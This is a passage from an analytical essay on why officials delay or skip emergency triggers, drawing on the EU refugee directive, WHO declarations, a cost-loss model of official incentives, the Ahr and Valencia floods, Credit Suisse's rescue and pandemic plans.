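In a 2018 book, the legal scholar Meltem İneli Ciğer gave six reasons why the Directive had not been used, including its vague definition and slow procedure. In March 2022 she wrote that events had shown how wrong she was, and that all six reasons came down to a lack of political will. She is right that neither the definition nor the procedure prevented activation, since the Council activated the Directive eight days after the invasion without changing either.

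Still, the vague wording made refusal easier. Malmström could tell reporters that the EU was not there yet without saying what would meet the threshold. If the Directive had specified 100,000 arrivals in a month, the Commission would have had to admit in October 2015 that the condition was met and then explain why it was not acting. The lack of political will also needs explaining, because governments had plenty of it in 2022.

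Fear of attracting more people may be one reason the EU did not activate the Temporary Protection Directive in 2015 but did for people fleeing Ukraine in 2022. According to İneli Ciğer, many member states believed that activation would encourage migrants to come, though this does not show that it would have. In 2015 the EU could still hope to reduce arrivals, and in March 2016 it made an agreement with Turkey to stop and return people crossing to the Greek islands. It had no such option with Ukraine, which borders four EU countries and whose citizens could already enter without a visa for 90 days. Refusing them temporary protection would not have kept them out, and would have pushed many into the ordinary asylum system, which the Directive was supposed to relieve. The Council expected about half of them to seek protection there.

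The unequal burden on member states does not by itself explain why the Directive went unused before 2022. Trauner and Valodskaite (2022) point out that a crisis usually affects only a few member states, which makes a majority hard to assemble, and *Why not Activated?*, an article based on official EU documents, concludes that governments were really worried about having to share responsibility. But the burden was just as lopsided in 2022, when the vote was unanimous. By 5 March, Poland had received 756,000 people and Romania 63,000, while most member states had received far fewer. The Directive also doesn't force a country to take people from its neighbours, since both the receiving state and the displaced person have to consent to a transfer.

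That voluntary arrangement may also explain why the countries under most pressure did not push harder in 2015. Gluns and Wessels, in *Waste of paper or useful tool?*, observe that not even Germany, which had admitted some of the largest numbers of people, tried to trigger the Directive. Activation would have obliged Germany to grant a set of rights without obliging other member states to take anyone in. In 2022 governments avoided much of this problem because Ukrainians could choose where to live, and many had relatives across the EU. The member states also agreed not to apply the rule that a country must take back people it has protected if they move to another.

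İneli Ciğer attributes the contrast partly to sympathy, arguing that governments acted because Ukrainians are white, Christian and European, and because the aggressor was Russia. Westlund and Chernenko (2026), in *Why the Temporary Protection Directive was Activated*, stress Russia's role and add Ukraine's long political integration with the EU. They found that the institutions justified activation mainly through solidarity and security and said little about a right to asylum. The Council's decision offers some evidence for this reading. In it, the Council presents the decision as part of the response to migratory pressure from the invasion, but also declares the EU's "resolute support for Ukraine".

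Comparing 2015 with 2022 cannot prove the point about sympathy, however, because the speed, the border, the visa rules and the enemy all differed. The treatment of different groups leaving Ukraine is better evidence. The Council required member states to protect Ukrainian citizens and people who already had refugee status in Ukraine. It also required them to give either temporary protection or an adequate national alternative to foreigners with permanent residence in Ukraine who could not safely go home. Member states could choose whether to protect foreign students and short-term workers, even those who could not safely go home. All these groups had fled the same war over the same borders in the same week. Most of the students and workers could probably return to their own countries, which explains part of the difference, but not why protection was optional for those who couldn't.

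The best explanation for all three episodes is that refusing to use the Directive served a purpose in 2011 and 2015, when governments still hoped to limit arrivals, but almost none in 2022. Sympathy probably made the 2022 decision faster and unanimous. The open definition allowed both outcomes, and Westlund and Chernenko call the Directive's use "less a matter of legal necessity than of political choice".

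### The WHO's single level of alarm

The WHO's emergency trigger is a declaration by its Director-General of a public health emergency of international concern. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that countries revised in 2005, define this as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Before deciding, the Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which hears from the affected country and gives advice. The Director-General can also issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and screening, but countries have no legal duty to follow them.

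The same regulations set a firmer test for an earlier step. A government that detects an outbreak must notify the WHO within 24 hours if it answers yes to any two of four questions: whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Each answer takes judgement, but the regulations fix the number of yes answers required and the deadline, which they don't do for the declaration itself.

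In March 2014 Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola, which had reached Liberia and Sierra Leone by the end of May. In June Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not convene an Emergency Committee until August. She declared an emergency on 8 August, after countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. Neither concern was relevant to whether the outbreak met the definition of an emergency, but the word "extraordinary" in that definition was vague enough that officials could wait without having to claim the outbreak didn't meet it.

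The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 January 2020, when China had confirmed a little over 500 cases and a few other countries had also found cases. Its members split almost evenly on whether to recommend a declaration. They were still divided when they met again the next day, and they advised against one for the time being. Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed their advice. A week later China had confirmed more than 7,700 cases, and the virus was passing between people in several other countries. The committee met again on 30 January and recommended a declaration, which Tedros made that day.

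Several members had given the all-or-nothing nature of the declaration as a reason to wait, and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. An expert who thinks that an outbreak needs more than routine attention but less than a worldwide alarm must recommend one or the other. If the criteria are vague, the expert can resolve the conflict by deciding that the event is not yet extraordinary, letting discomfort about the response influence how they interpret the threshold. Schelling's series of small steps avoids this by giving officials a limited response to make while the evidence is still weak.

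It is unclear how much harm the eight-day delay did. An independent panel that reviewed the pandemic in 2021 thought the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, but it also found that many governments did little for weeks after the declaration, so they might have responded the same way to an earlier one.

The 2024 amendments to the regulations, which took effect on 19 September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them, created a new level called a "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that already counts as an international emergency and meets several further conditions, which again contain no numbers. The disease must be spreading widely within and between several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require faster and stronger international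 action involving the whole of government and society.

The amendment added a level above the international emergency, while the committee in January 2020 wanted one below it. An expert who thought on 22 January that it was too early for an international emergency could hardly have voted for a pandemic emergency. The international emergency is still the first step up from routine work, and its threshold is as high as before. But experts may be readier to recommend it now that it is no longer the WHO's highest alert.

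### The case for leaving the terms open

The argument for vague thresholds is that people write rules with the last crisis in mind, and the next one will look different. Beirens and colleagues count the breadth of the term "mass influx" as a strength because it covers both a sudden rush and a slow build-up.

Ukraine gives the argument some support. If the drafters had set a numerical threshold in 2001, they might well have used asylum applications, the measure the Commission cited in January 2015. Ukrainians could enter without a visa and did not have to apply for anything in their first weeks, so a count of applications would have understated the influx when a decision was most useful. The open wording let the Council use border crossings and forecasts instead.

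The WHO's experience supports it more strongly. Before the 2005 revision, the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They did not cover SARS, a new disease that spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, and they would not have covered the coronavirus in 2020, because a list of known diseases cannot include a new one.

The defence of flexibility is much weaker for the cases in which officials held back. The Directive followed a war in Kosovo that had driven refugees across Europe, so an exodus from the Syrian war was close to the kind of emergency it was meant to cover. Ebola was a known virus that had already crossed borders by June 2014, though never before on such a scale. In both cases, flexibility let officials put off deciding whether the threshold had been met, and it did not help them recognise the emergency.

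The Directive could keep its open definition and still set a fixed procedure for applying it. Beirens and colleagues recommended adding a non-exhaustive list of indicators, so that an unforeseen kind of influx could still qualify. The EU's asylum agency would have to check the facts against the list before the Commission decided whether to make a proposal. The Commission and the Council could still refuse, but in a year like 2015 they would have had to do so with the agency's findings in front of them.

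## What activation costs the official who orders it

World Health Organization officials who delayed an Ebola declaration in 2014 worried about angering governments, and federal staff in Katrina worried about wasting money on help that nobody had requested. An official who starts an emergency measure too early has to answer for a visible and expensive mistake. If she starts too late, the public usually suffers far more than she does, so waiting can be sensible for her even when it is bad for everyone else.

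### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters have a standard rule for deciding when to protect against bad weather that may not come. Suppose that activation costs C whether or not the event happens, and averts a loss of L if it does. Waiting costs L with probability p, which is pL on average. Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

Suppose an evacuation of the invented river town costs $1 million in wages, buses and closed shops, and prevents $20 million of harm if a flood comes, with deaths and injuries counted in money. The mayor should order an evacuation whenever the chance of a flood is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. This means accepting many false activations. If she evacuated on a hundred separate forecasts of 10 per cent, no flood would follow about ninety of the evacuations, but the town would spend $100 million to prevent about $200 million of harm.

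L covers only the loss that activation can still avert, so it shrinks as the water rises. Suppose the mayor could wait three hours for a forecast that shows for certain whether the flood is coming, but evacuating then would prevent only half the harm. If the flood is coming, waiting means paying $1 million for the late evacuation and losing $10 million that evacuating now would have saved. The average cost of waiting is therefore $11p million, where p is the probability of a flood, against $1 million for evacuating now. She should evacuate now if p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Real forecasts are rarely certain, which makes waiting even less attractive.

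### The official's own threshold

The mayor does not personally pay the $1 million or lose the $20 million. Suppose she loses 1 unit of whatever she values in her job after a false activation, 2 units after a missed flood, and nothing after a justified evacuation. If the probability of a flood is p, she expects to lose 1 − p by giving the order and 2p by waiting. Giving the order is better for her only when p is above one third. More generally, if she loses a after a false activation and b after a missed event, her threshold is a / (a + b).

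When the forecast probability is between 5 and 33 per cent, waiting is better for the mayor but worse for the town. At 20 per cent, for instance, waiting costs the town $4 million on average, while evacuating costs it $1 million. The mayor, however, expects to lose 0.4 by waiting and 0.8 by evacuating, so she may wait even if she understands the forecast perfectly.

Blame, liability and elections change her two numbers. The figures below are invented, but they show which way each change pushes her.

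| Situation | Cost to her of a false activation | Cost to her of a missed event | She acts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| She can cite a written rule, which halves the blame for a false activation | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| An inquiry has only an even chance of blaming her for a missed event | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Voters credit her for relief after the flood, which offsets most of the blame | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
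| A missed event ruins her | 1 | 19 | 5% |

The mayor's threshold matches the town's only if a missed flood is 19 times as bad for her as a false activation. If it is 99 times as bad, she will evacuate at a 1 per cent chance of flooding, which is too early for the town. The second row supports writing triggers down, because a mayor who followed the council's rule can share the blame with the council. An automatic trigger, such as an insurance payout tied to wind speed, removes her calculation.

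### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) compares US disaster spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. In elections from 1988 to 2004, doubling relief payments before the election added only about half a percentage point to the incumbent's vote share (Malhotra 2012, *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent*).

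An evacuation order is harder for residents to overlook than a preparedness budget. The finding about budgets applies to activation only because the benefit in both cases is harm that never happens. Other research suggests that voters notice how officials respond once the damage is visible. The political scientists John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found in 2011 that presidents lost votes when they turned down a governor's request for disaster aid, and that the governor gained votes. This gives an official a reason to be generous after a flood, but little reason to order an evacuation before one.

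Living through a disaster may not change whether voters support spending on preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research in *Political Behavior* that attributed opposition to poor information about the advantages of preparedness over relief, rather than to inexperience with disasters.

### The Ahr valley, July 2021

The Ahr, a small river in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, flooded on the night of 14 July 2021, killing 135 people. The district of Ahrweiler was in charge of the response, under its elected head, or Landrat, Jürgen Pföhler. The district's operations team declared alarm level 4 at 17:40 and level 5, the disaster alarm, at about 22:00. At 23:09 the district recommended that people within 50 metres of the river leave.

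Prosecutors in Koblenz investigated Pföhler and the leader of the operations team for negligent homicide and dropped the case in April 2024. Rhineland-Palatinate's justice ministry gave a parliamentary committee a detailed account of their findings (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2024). Fear of a false alarm is not among the causes the prosecutors identified.

Poor information was the main reason the team did not recognise the danger to the towns on the lower Ahr until about 21:00. The forecasts led the team to expect an ordinary storm, so it planned to pump out cellars and stack sandbags. Most emergency calls went to a control centre in Koblenz, where nobody was responsible for combining them into a picture of the whole district. Each municipality's crews used separate radio channels, mobile reception in the operations room was poor, and firefighters upstream were too busy to report.

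The team's estimate of p in the cost-loss rule was too low. A leader who believes a flood is manageable will not evacuate whether the threshold is 5 per cent or 33 per cent, so changing his incentives that evening would have done little. However, the prosecutors were looking for breaches of duty, and officials rarely volunteer that they were afraid of looking foolish, so some reluctance may have gone unrecorded.

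Pföhler's absence also caused delays. He was in the operations room only between about 19:00 and 20:00, and he had never set up the administrative staff that should have supported it. More than an hour passed between the disaster alarm and the warning to residents, partly because the team had to reach him and others by telephone or email. The prosecutors concluded that he had effectively abandoned his responsibility. But they doubted that his presence would have changed the decisions, because a politician without expertise would probably have followed the team leader's advice.

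The disaster alarm was a weak trigger. It was discretionary, and its only prescribed effect was to put the district in command, which had already happened at 17:40. Declaring it earlier would not have moved anyone out of the valley unless someone had also decided to evacuate. The prosecutors thought an explicit call to evacuate was urgently needed from 21:00. Their expert witness believed that by then a mass evacuation could no longer succeed and might have killed more people.

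Incentives probably mattered more in the years before the flood. The prosecutors found that the district had no adequate command plan or system for handling information, and left it to chance which members of the operations team would answer their pagers. Fixing this would have taken money and effort, and voters would hardly have noticed, so Healy and Malhotra's results would predict this kind of neglect.

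### Who paid for the Ahr failure

The officials faced little more than a long criminal investigation. Under German law, failing to act counts as the cause of a death only if acting would almost certainly have prevented it, not just reduced the risk. Prosecutors could not meet that standard because firefighters had warned many of the people who later died. Some of those warned had refused to leave their homes, and others had gone back to rescue belongings from cellars and garages.

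The law also protects officials from being judged in hindsight, because courts must disregard what became known only later, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte*, a legal note by the region's senior prosecutors, the Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz. The same office's *Ahrtal FAQ* adds that prosecutors may not bring charges when they think an acquittal is more likely than a conviction. It stresses that closing the case was not a verdict on the quality of the emergency response. In June 2026 the higher regional court in Koblenz rejected a last attempt by the parents of a 22-year-old victim to force a prosecution, partly because their 4,208-page application did not set out the facts in its own words, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Eltern trauern um Tochter*.

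These are reasonable protections for a defendant, but they make criminal law less effective at offsetting officials' fear of acting too early. The more uncertain it is whether a warning would have worked, the harder it is to convict someone for not giving it.

The political consequences came sooner. Rhein-Zeitung's *Fünf Jahre Ahrtal-Flut* records that Pföhler retired in October 2021 because of ill health and that the state's interior minister, Roger Lewentz, resigned a year later. A parliamentary inquiry also began work in October 2021. The motion for it, *Einsetzung eines Untersuchungsausschusses zur Flutkatastrophe in Rheinland-Pfalz* (Baldauf, 2021), came from the opposition Christian Democrats and put the state government's responsibility first. Pföhler, who ran the district, was also a Christian Democrat, which suggests that blame can depend on who calls for the inquiry.

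A disciplinary case had already cut Pföhler's pension by a third. In late 2026 the state went to court to take away the rest for breaches of duty, Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nach Ahrtal-Flut* reports. By early December the court had not set a hearing date, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Disziplinarklage gegen Pföhler*. Pföhler denies the accusations. A penalty that may arrive more than five years later probably influences an official during a flood less than the complaints she expects the next morning.

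### Valencia, October 2024

On 29 October 2024, floods killed 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The national weather agency put the province on red alert at 7:36 that morning. Around midday, the regional president, Carlos Mazón, told reporters that the storm should weaken by about 18:00 (RTVE, *La jueza de la dana pide al Tribunal Superior de Justicia valenciano*, 2026). The regional government sent its alert to mobile phones at 20:11, more than twelve and a half hours after the red alert.

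There is some evidence in this case that officials hesitated over the measure itself. Jorge Suárez, a senior emergency official, testified that the alert was late because officials were debating whether to confine residents to their homes and were replacing words that seemed too Catalan (Ballester, 2026, *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón*). The argument about vocabulary had nothing to do with false alarms. The debate about confinement fits the mayor's calculation, because confining a province is expensive and embarrassing if the flood does not come, but it could also reflect doubts about whether the region had the legal power to do it.

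The officials held the alert while they debated confinement, but they could have sent a warning separately. Telling people to stay off the roads and go upstairs disrupts their evening, while confinement closes businesses and raises legal questions. The warning has a much lower C, so its threshold is also lower, and it can still save people after the roads have flooded.

Confusion over responsibility is better documented. Salomé Pradas, the regional minister for emergencies, said she had learned only that day that the phone-alert system existed. A senior official from her own department testified that the system had long been well known there. Pradas also said technicians were responsible for the message. RTVE obtained a recording from about 19:00, when the town of Paiporta was already flooding, in which she specifies which information channels the text should mention.

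Mazón was at a restaurant from about 15:00 until shortly before 19:47. His absence drew most of the public anger, but it now matters less legally. In March 2026 the region's high court found that he had no duty to coordinate the response, and the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, accepted this. Antena 3's *La jueza de la DANA asume la decisión del TSJCV* quotes her order, which places that duty on the directors of the flood plan, including Pradas. She also notes that the region never declared a "catastrophic emergency".

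Officials also lacked information for part of the afternoon. The national river authority sent no message about the flow in the Poyo ravine, where much of the worst flooding began, between 16:13 and 18:43. This is a serious defence for the hours before 18:43, but it does not explain the 88 minutes between the 18:43 message and the phone alert.

The criminal case was still at the investigation stage in mid-November 2026. According to Ballester (2026), in *La jueza de la dana de Valencia pide al TSJCV que investigue*, the judge is investigating the 230 deaths as reckless homicides and can extend the investigation six months at a time without limit. Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, were the formal suspects in February, when the judge asked the high court to investigate Mazón. In late October, Marco (2026), in *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*, wrote that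 Mazón had joined the proceedings as a kind of "potential suspect".

On 13 October the judge found "clear indications" that deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city, were avoidable (Europa Press, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes*, 2026). She reasoned that an alert telling people to go to higher floors could have saved lives (Barrionuevo, *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso*, 2026). A month later she was examining a failed meeting about the risk at the Forata dam and had declined to investigate mayors, who in her view had no legal duty to protect residents in this emergency (Marco, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*, 2026).

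Her findings are harsher than the Koblenz prosecutors', but "clear indications" during an investigation is a much lower standard than the near certainty a German conviction would require. If a court eventually convicts Pradas, officials elsewhere in Spain will have reason to think that missing a flood puts them at greater personal risk than they had assumed.

### Whether false alarms wear out the public

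An official may also hesitate for the public's sake. If a false activation leads residents to ignore the next warning, it does more harm than the wasted evacuation alone.

Studies disagree about how often this happens. In a 2009 paper on US tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas. Their data don't show how individuals responded to warnings. In a laboratory study that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015, participants decided whether to salt icy roads. They trusted and followed advice less when it had produced many false alarms, but a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference.

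Surveys of people who faced real warnings are more reassuring. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents in the Carolinas in 1996, when Hurricane Fran followed Hurricane Bertha by less than two months. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left for Fran. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and reported in 2019 that the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. People had little idea what that rate was. Survey answers may differ from what people do in a storm, so these results do not overturn the evidence from tornado deaths.

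The rule can include the further damage, F, that each false activation does by weakening later responses. The threshold then becomes (C + F) / (L + F). If F equals the cost of the evacuation, the river town's threshold rises from 5 per cent to 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent. F would have to be eight and a half times the cost of the evacuation to justify waiting until the probability reaches one third. The studies give a reason to avoid careless warnings, but they offer little support for a threshold as high as the mayor's.

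People also ignore warnings for other reasons. Fire chiefs in the Ahr valley described residents who stood ankle-deep in water and still refused to leave their houses.

### Rationing care without a declaration

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some American officials did not use one such trigger, the declaration of crisis standards of care, but hospitals carried out the measures anyway. These standards are rules for treating patients when a hospital can no longer give everyone the usual care, including rules for deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, a state government is supposed to declare them formally, which is meant to give hospitals common rules and their staff legal protection.

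States differed in who could activate crisis standards of care. Idaho gave the authority to the director of its health department, Dave Jeppesen, who consulted an advisory committee. He activated the standards for the north of the state in early September 2021 and for the whole state on 16 September. New Mexico's governor allowed their use by executive order in December 2020. Montana left the decision to individual hospitals, and St. Peter's Health in Helena adopted crisis standards in September 2021.

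New York's governor did not declare crisis standards of care in the spring of 2020, when New York City's hospitals were among the most overwhelmed in the country. Some doctors connected two patients to one ventilator, hospitals shortened dialysis sessions, and nurses looked after far more patients than usual. Alaska's largest hospital, Providence Alaska Medical Center, announced in mid-September 2021 that it was rationing care, and the state activated its crisis standards about a week later.

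Hospitals went ahead because their patients could not wait. If a mayor delays an evacuation, residents stay at home, but a doctor with two patients and one bed has to choose between them that night even if the governor delays a declaration. The governor's delay leaves the doctor to make that decision without agreed rules.

Declaring has obvious drawbacks for the governor, because it means announcing that the health system can no longer cope and drawing attention to explicit rules about who may be left untreated. In March 2020 disability-rights groups filed federal complaints against several states' rationing plans, and Alabama withdrew its ventilator criteria the following month. Not declaring is less risky for the governor, because few deaths can be traced to the absence of a declaration. New York also passed a law in April 2020 that shielded health workers from many lawsuits, so they received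 one of the main benefits of a declaration without the governor having to make one.

Officials also had better reasons to hold back. The plans focused on ventilators, but hospitals were often short of nurses, and that shortage worsened gradually, with no clear moment when ordinary care ended. A declaration made too early might have encouraged hospitals to lower their standards while beds were free elsewhere. But leaving each hospital to manage alone also left beds unused. In late March 2020, Elmhurst Hospital in Queens was overwhelmed while other hospitals in New York City still had room.

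## Plans that were bypassed or could not have worked

New York's hospitals rationed care in 2020 without the declaration that planners had expected, so a trigger can go unused even when people carry out the measures attached to it. Knowing that a plan went unused is therefore not enough to judge it. Officials may have neglected a plan that would have worked, or set it aside for a better option. The plan may also have been unworkable, in which case following it would have wasted hours.

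### A test for unused plans

Each of these could happen in the river town. The mayor neglects the evacuation plan if the buses are fuelled and the drivers practised in April, but she never thinks of the plan. She sets it aside if she reads it with the river at 5.0 metres, learns that a train at the station can take everyone out in an hour, and records why she is using the train. The plan could not work under any mayor if it calls for moving a thousand people in five hours and the town has one 40-seat bus that makes one round trip an hour, because the bus can carry only 200 people in that time.

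Three questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Did the plan have the staff, money, equipment and legal powers it needed?
2. Had the people who would carry it out practised it in realistic conditions?
3. Did the decision-makers consider it at the time and reject it for reasons they stated?

If all three answers are yes, officials probably set aside a usable plan. If only the last answer is no, they probably neglected the plan. A shortage of resources suggests the plan could not have worked, unless the missing items could have arrived in time. Exercises matter because they often reveal shortages that nobody noticed in the written plan.

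It also matters when the reasons for not using a plan were given. The claim that the Katrina annex was only for surprises was made after the storm, which points to neglect. But the annex's Supplement had also not been issued, so the case doesn't fit neatly into any category. Even reasons given in time can be bad ones. The test helps explain why a plan went unused, but it doesn't show whether officials chose well.

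### Credit Suisse's resolution plan

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had been through years of losses, fines and scandals when its customers withdrew about CHF 130 billion between October and late December 2022 (a Swiss franc was worth roughly a dollar). Another run began on 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. On Sunday 19 March the authorities announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take over Credit Suisse.

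The Swiss authorities had prepared a different plan, based on a procedure called resolution that governments agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis. Resolution keeps a failing bank's essential services running without making taxpayers cover its losses. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, can order it when a bank reaches the "point of non-viability" and cannot carry on alone. FINMA had planned a bail-in, in which it would cancel the bank's shares and convert certain bonds into new shares.

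A hypothetical bank has assets of 100 and owes 80 to depositors and 12 to holders of these bonds, which leaves shareholders a cushion of 8. If it loses 6, the cushion shrinks to 2. A bail-in cancels the debt of 12 and makes the bondholders the bank's owners, leaving it with assets of 94, debts of 80 and a cushion of 14. According to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which wrote the international standards for resolution, a bail-in would have raised Credit Suisse's core capital to about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Large banks usually hold about a third of that.

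In October 2022, FINMA began drafting the order to restructure Credit Suisse. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) records that in November FINMA tested the valuations on current data from the bank, with US and British authorities taking part. The test could not show whether customers would keep their money in the restructured bank. By the evening of 18 March 2023, the order was ready to sign, and FINMA's chair had asked the banker Sergio Ermotti whether he would run the bank after the restructuring.

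The plan's main weakness was that a bail-in reduces what a bank owes but does not supply cash to pay depositors who want to leave. For that cash, FINMA was counting on a public liquidity backstop, under which the government guarantees central bank loans to the bank. The Financial Stability Board had recommended such backstops in 2016, but the Swiss government had not put one into law. In November 2022 it considered introducing one by emergency order but held back, partly because Credit Suisse feared that the announcement would alarm the markets. It issued the order on 16 March 2023, three days before the plan might have needed the backstop.

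### Why the authorities chose UBS

| | Prepared resolution | Takeover by UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive CHF 3 billion in UBS shares |
| Holders of the riskiest bonds (about CHF 16 billion) | Lose everything | Lose everything |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Become the new shareholders | Keep their bonds |
| Main public support | CHF 100 billion backstop | CHF 100 billion backstop, further central bank loans of up to CHF 100 billion, and a CHF 9 billion guarantee against losses |

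The authorities doubted that a bail-in would end the run. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements on 15 March, so its customers were less worried about its capital than about whether it had a future. A takeover by a bank they trusted addressed that concern by Monday morning. Officials also worried that converting more than CHF 50 billion of bonds, just after several US banks had failed, would spread panic to other banks.

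There is some evidence against this second worry. Representatives of 13 large investors told the Financial Stability Board's reviewers in July 2023 that the market had expected bondholders to take losses, and that they had seen Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank. But they said this four months after the danger had passed, while officials had only one weekend to judge the danger.

American law added another risk. US investors held many of the bonds, and converting them into shares counted as a sale, which the bank had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless the sale was exempt. The SEC could not confirm an exemption in advance, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its own lawyers' opinion. SEC staff also thought that a bank would struggle to compile the required disclosures over a weekend. But FINMA had prepared an approach that it expected to comply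 with US law, and the Financial Stability Board found that no material obstacle remained.

The Board concluded that resolution was an "executable alternative" and that the case vindicated its framework. The Board had an interest in that conclusion because the plan followed the Board's own standards, and it consulted the authorities whose decision it was reviewing. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee, which held 79 hearings and examined internal records, agreed that the restructuring plan was fully developed but noted that the authorities considered it risky.

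The two reviews differ over what would have happened without the UBS merger. FINMA says that it would have ordered the bail-in on 19 March, when the bank had reached the point of non-viability, if the merger talks had failed. The committee could not establish this. The authorities had also prepared for temporary public ownership and considered forcing a sale to UBS, and they apparently "had not yet agreed on a Plan B". Nobody took minutes at their steering committee's meetings from 17 to 19 March. On the committee's more cautious account, FINMA might not have ordered the bail-in even with the threshold met and the order ready to sign.

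Credit Suisse is a fairly clear case of a plan being set aside. Officials had considered the plan for months and had reasons at the time for preferring something else. But the Federal Council, the seven-member cabinet that had to approve the rescue, heard what the alternatives would cost only on 18 March, and only orally, although officials had been working on the estimates since January.

The committee judged the takeover appropriate. It adopted its report unanimously and found no misconduct by the authorities that had caused the crisis (Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee, 2024). Markets calmed, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023 without having used it. The takeover's success does not show that the bail-in would have failed.

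The takeover also had drawbacks that the plan would have avoided. Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, said that it overturned the order in which creditors were expected to take losses, and GRIP's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* notes that the plan would have involved less public support. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that FINMA had lacked a sufficient legal basis for wiping out the riskiest bonds, and FINMA said it would appeal. Switzerland can hardly repeat the takeover if UBS fails, because there is no larger Swiss bank to buy it, and the authorities may then have to use the kind of plan they avoided in 2023.

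### The American pandemic playbook

After the West African Ebola epidemic, staff at the White House's National Security Council wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks, including those caused by novel coronaviruses. The playbook, finished in 2016, listed questions for officials at each stage of an outbreak, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment and whether to release more from the national stockpile. The news site Politico published it on 25 March 2020 and estimated that, had the government followed it, a federal effort to buy protective equipment would have begun about two months earlier.

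In May 2020 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said the Obama administration had left no game plan for a pandemic. He withdrew the claim a few days later. The White House made a better argument, that newer plans had superseded the Obama administration's playbook. The Trump administration had published a biodefence strategy in 2018. Officials had also written a pandemic crisis action plan that year, and agencies adapted it for COVID-19 in March 2020.

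Replacing a plan is an improvement only if the new plan is usable, and the evidence that this one was usable is poor. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services led Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic beginning in China. The draft report described confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of money and equipment. The exercise was something like a test of the newer plan, and it left officials with a written warning that the plan lacked resources.

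The third question is harder to answer. When Politico asked about the playbook, the White House said it was out of date, but that does not show that anyone compared the two plans in January. A former official who served under both presidents told Politico that the playbook had ended up on a shelf and that many agency leaders may not have known of it. The dispute over which document was current matters less than the shortages, which would have hampered officials under either plan.

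### The UK's influenza strategy

Britain's only national pandemic strategy was published in 2011 and written for influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that the government never properly tested it, never updated it, and effectively abandoned it when the coronavirus arrived. Officials had noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", but they meant only minor changes.

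The strategy's planning assumptions explain why ministers dropped it. In the worst case, half the population would have symptoms and 2.5 per cent of those people would die, which is 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. The aim was to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading and that healthy people should carry on as normally as possible. It did not mention suppression, which means reducing infections enough to keep most people from catching the disease.

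Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, called the strategy "woefully inadequate". He had been responsible for it for about 18 months before the pandemic, so he had an obvious interest in blaming it, but the Inquiry largely agreed. It criticised the strategy for describing what to expect in a severe outbreak instead of setting out what to do and who should do it.

The strategy is an awkward case for the test. The government could have carried out much of it, by giving advice, relying on people to follow it and making room for the dead, but the strategy included no means of preventing deaths on that scale. Ministers abandoned the decision made in 2011 when they faced the prospect of accepting those deaths. The plan could not have achieved what they wanted by late March 2020, however closely they followed it.

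British health officials routinely used testing, contact tracing and isolation for rare and dangerous infections such as Ebola. But a separate programme handled these diseases, and nobody had prepared to expand its methods to a pandemic. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that lockdown was an intervention "contrived in real time", with no guidelines on when to use it.

Several officials concluded that it was better to plan less and build general capabilities, such as laboratories and contact tracers. Christopher Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, said, "we were overreliant on plans, period". General capabilities would have been more useful than an influenza plan against an unfamiliar virus, but they do not determine when to act. A country with excellent laboratories can still close its schools two weeks too late, so the Inquiry also wants ministers to have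 a range of measures worked out beforehand, with their likely costs and benefits.

### The Civil Contingencies Act

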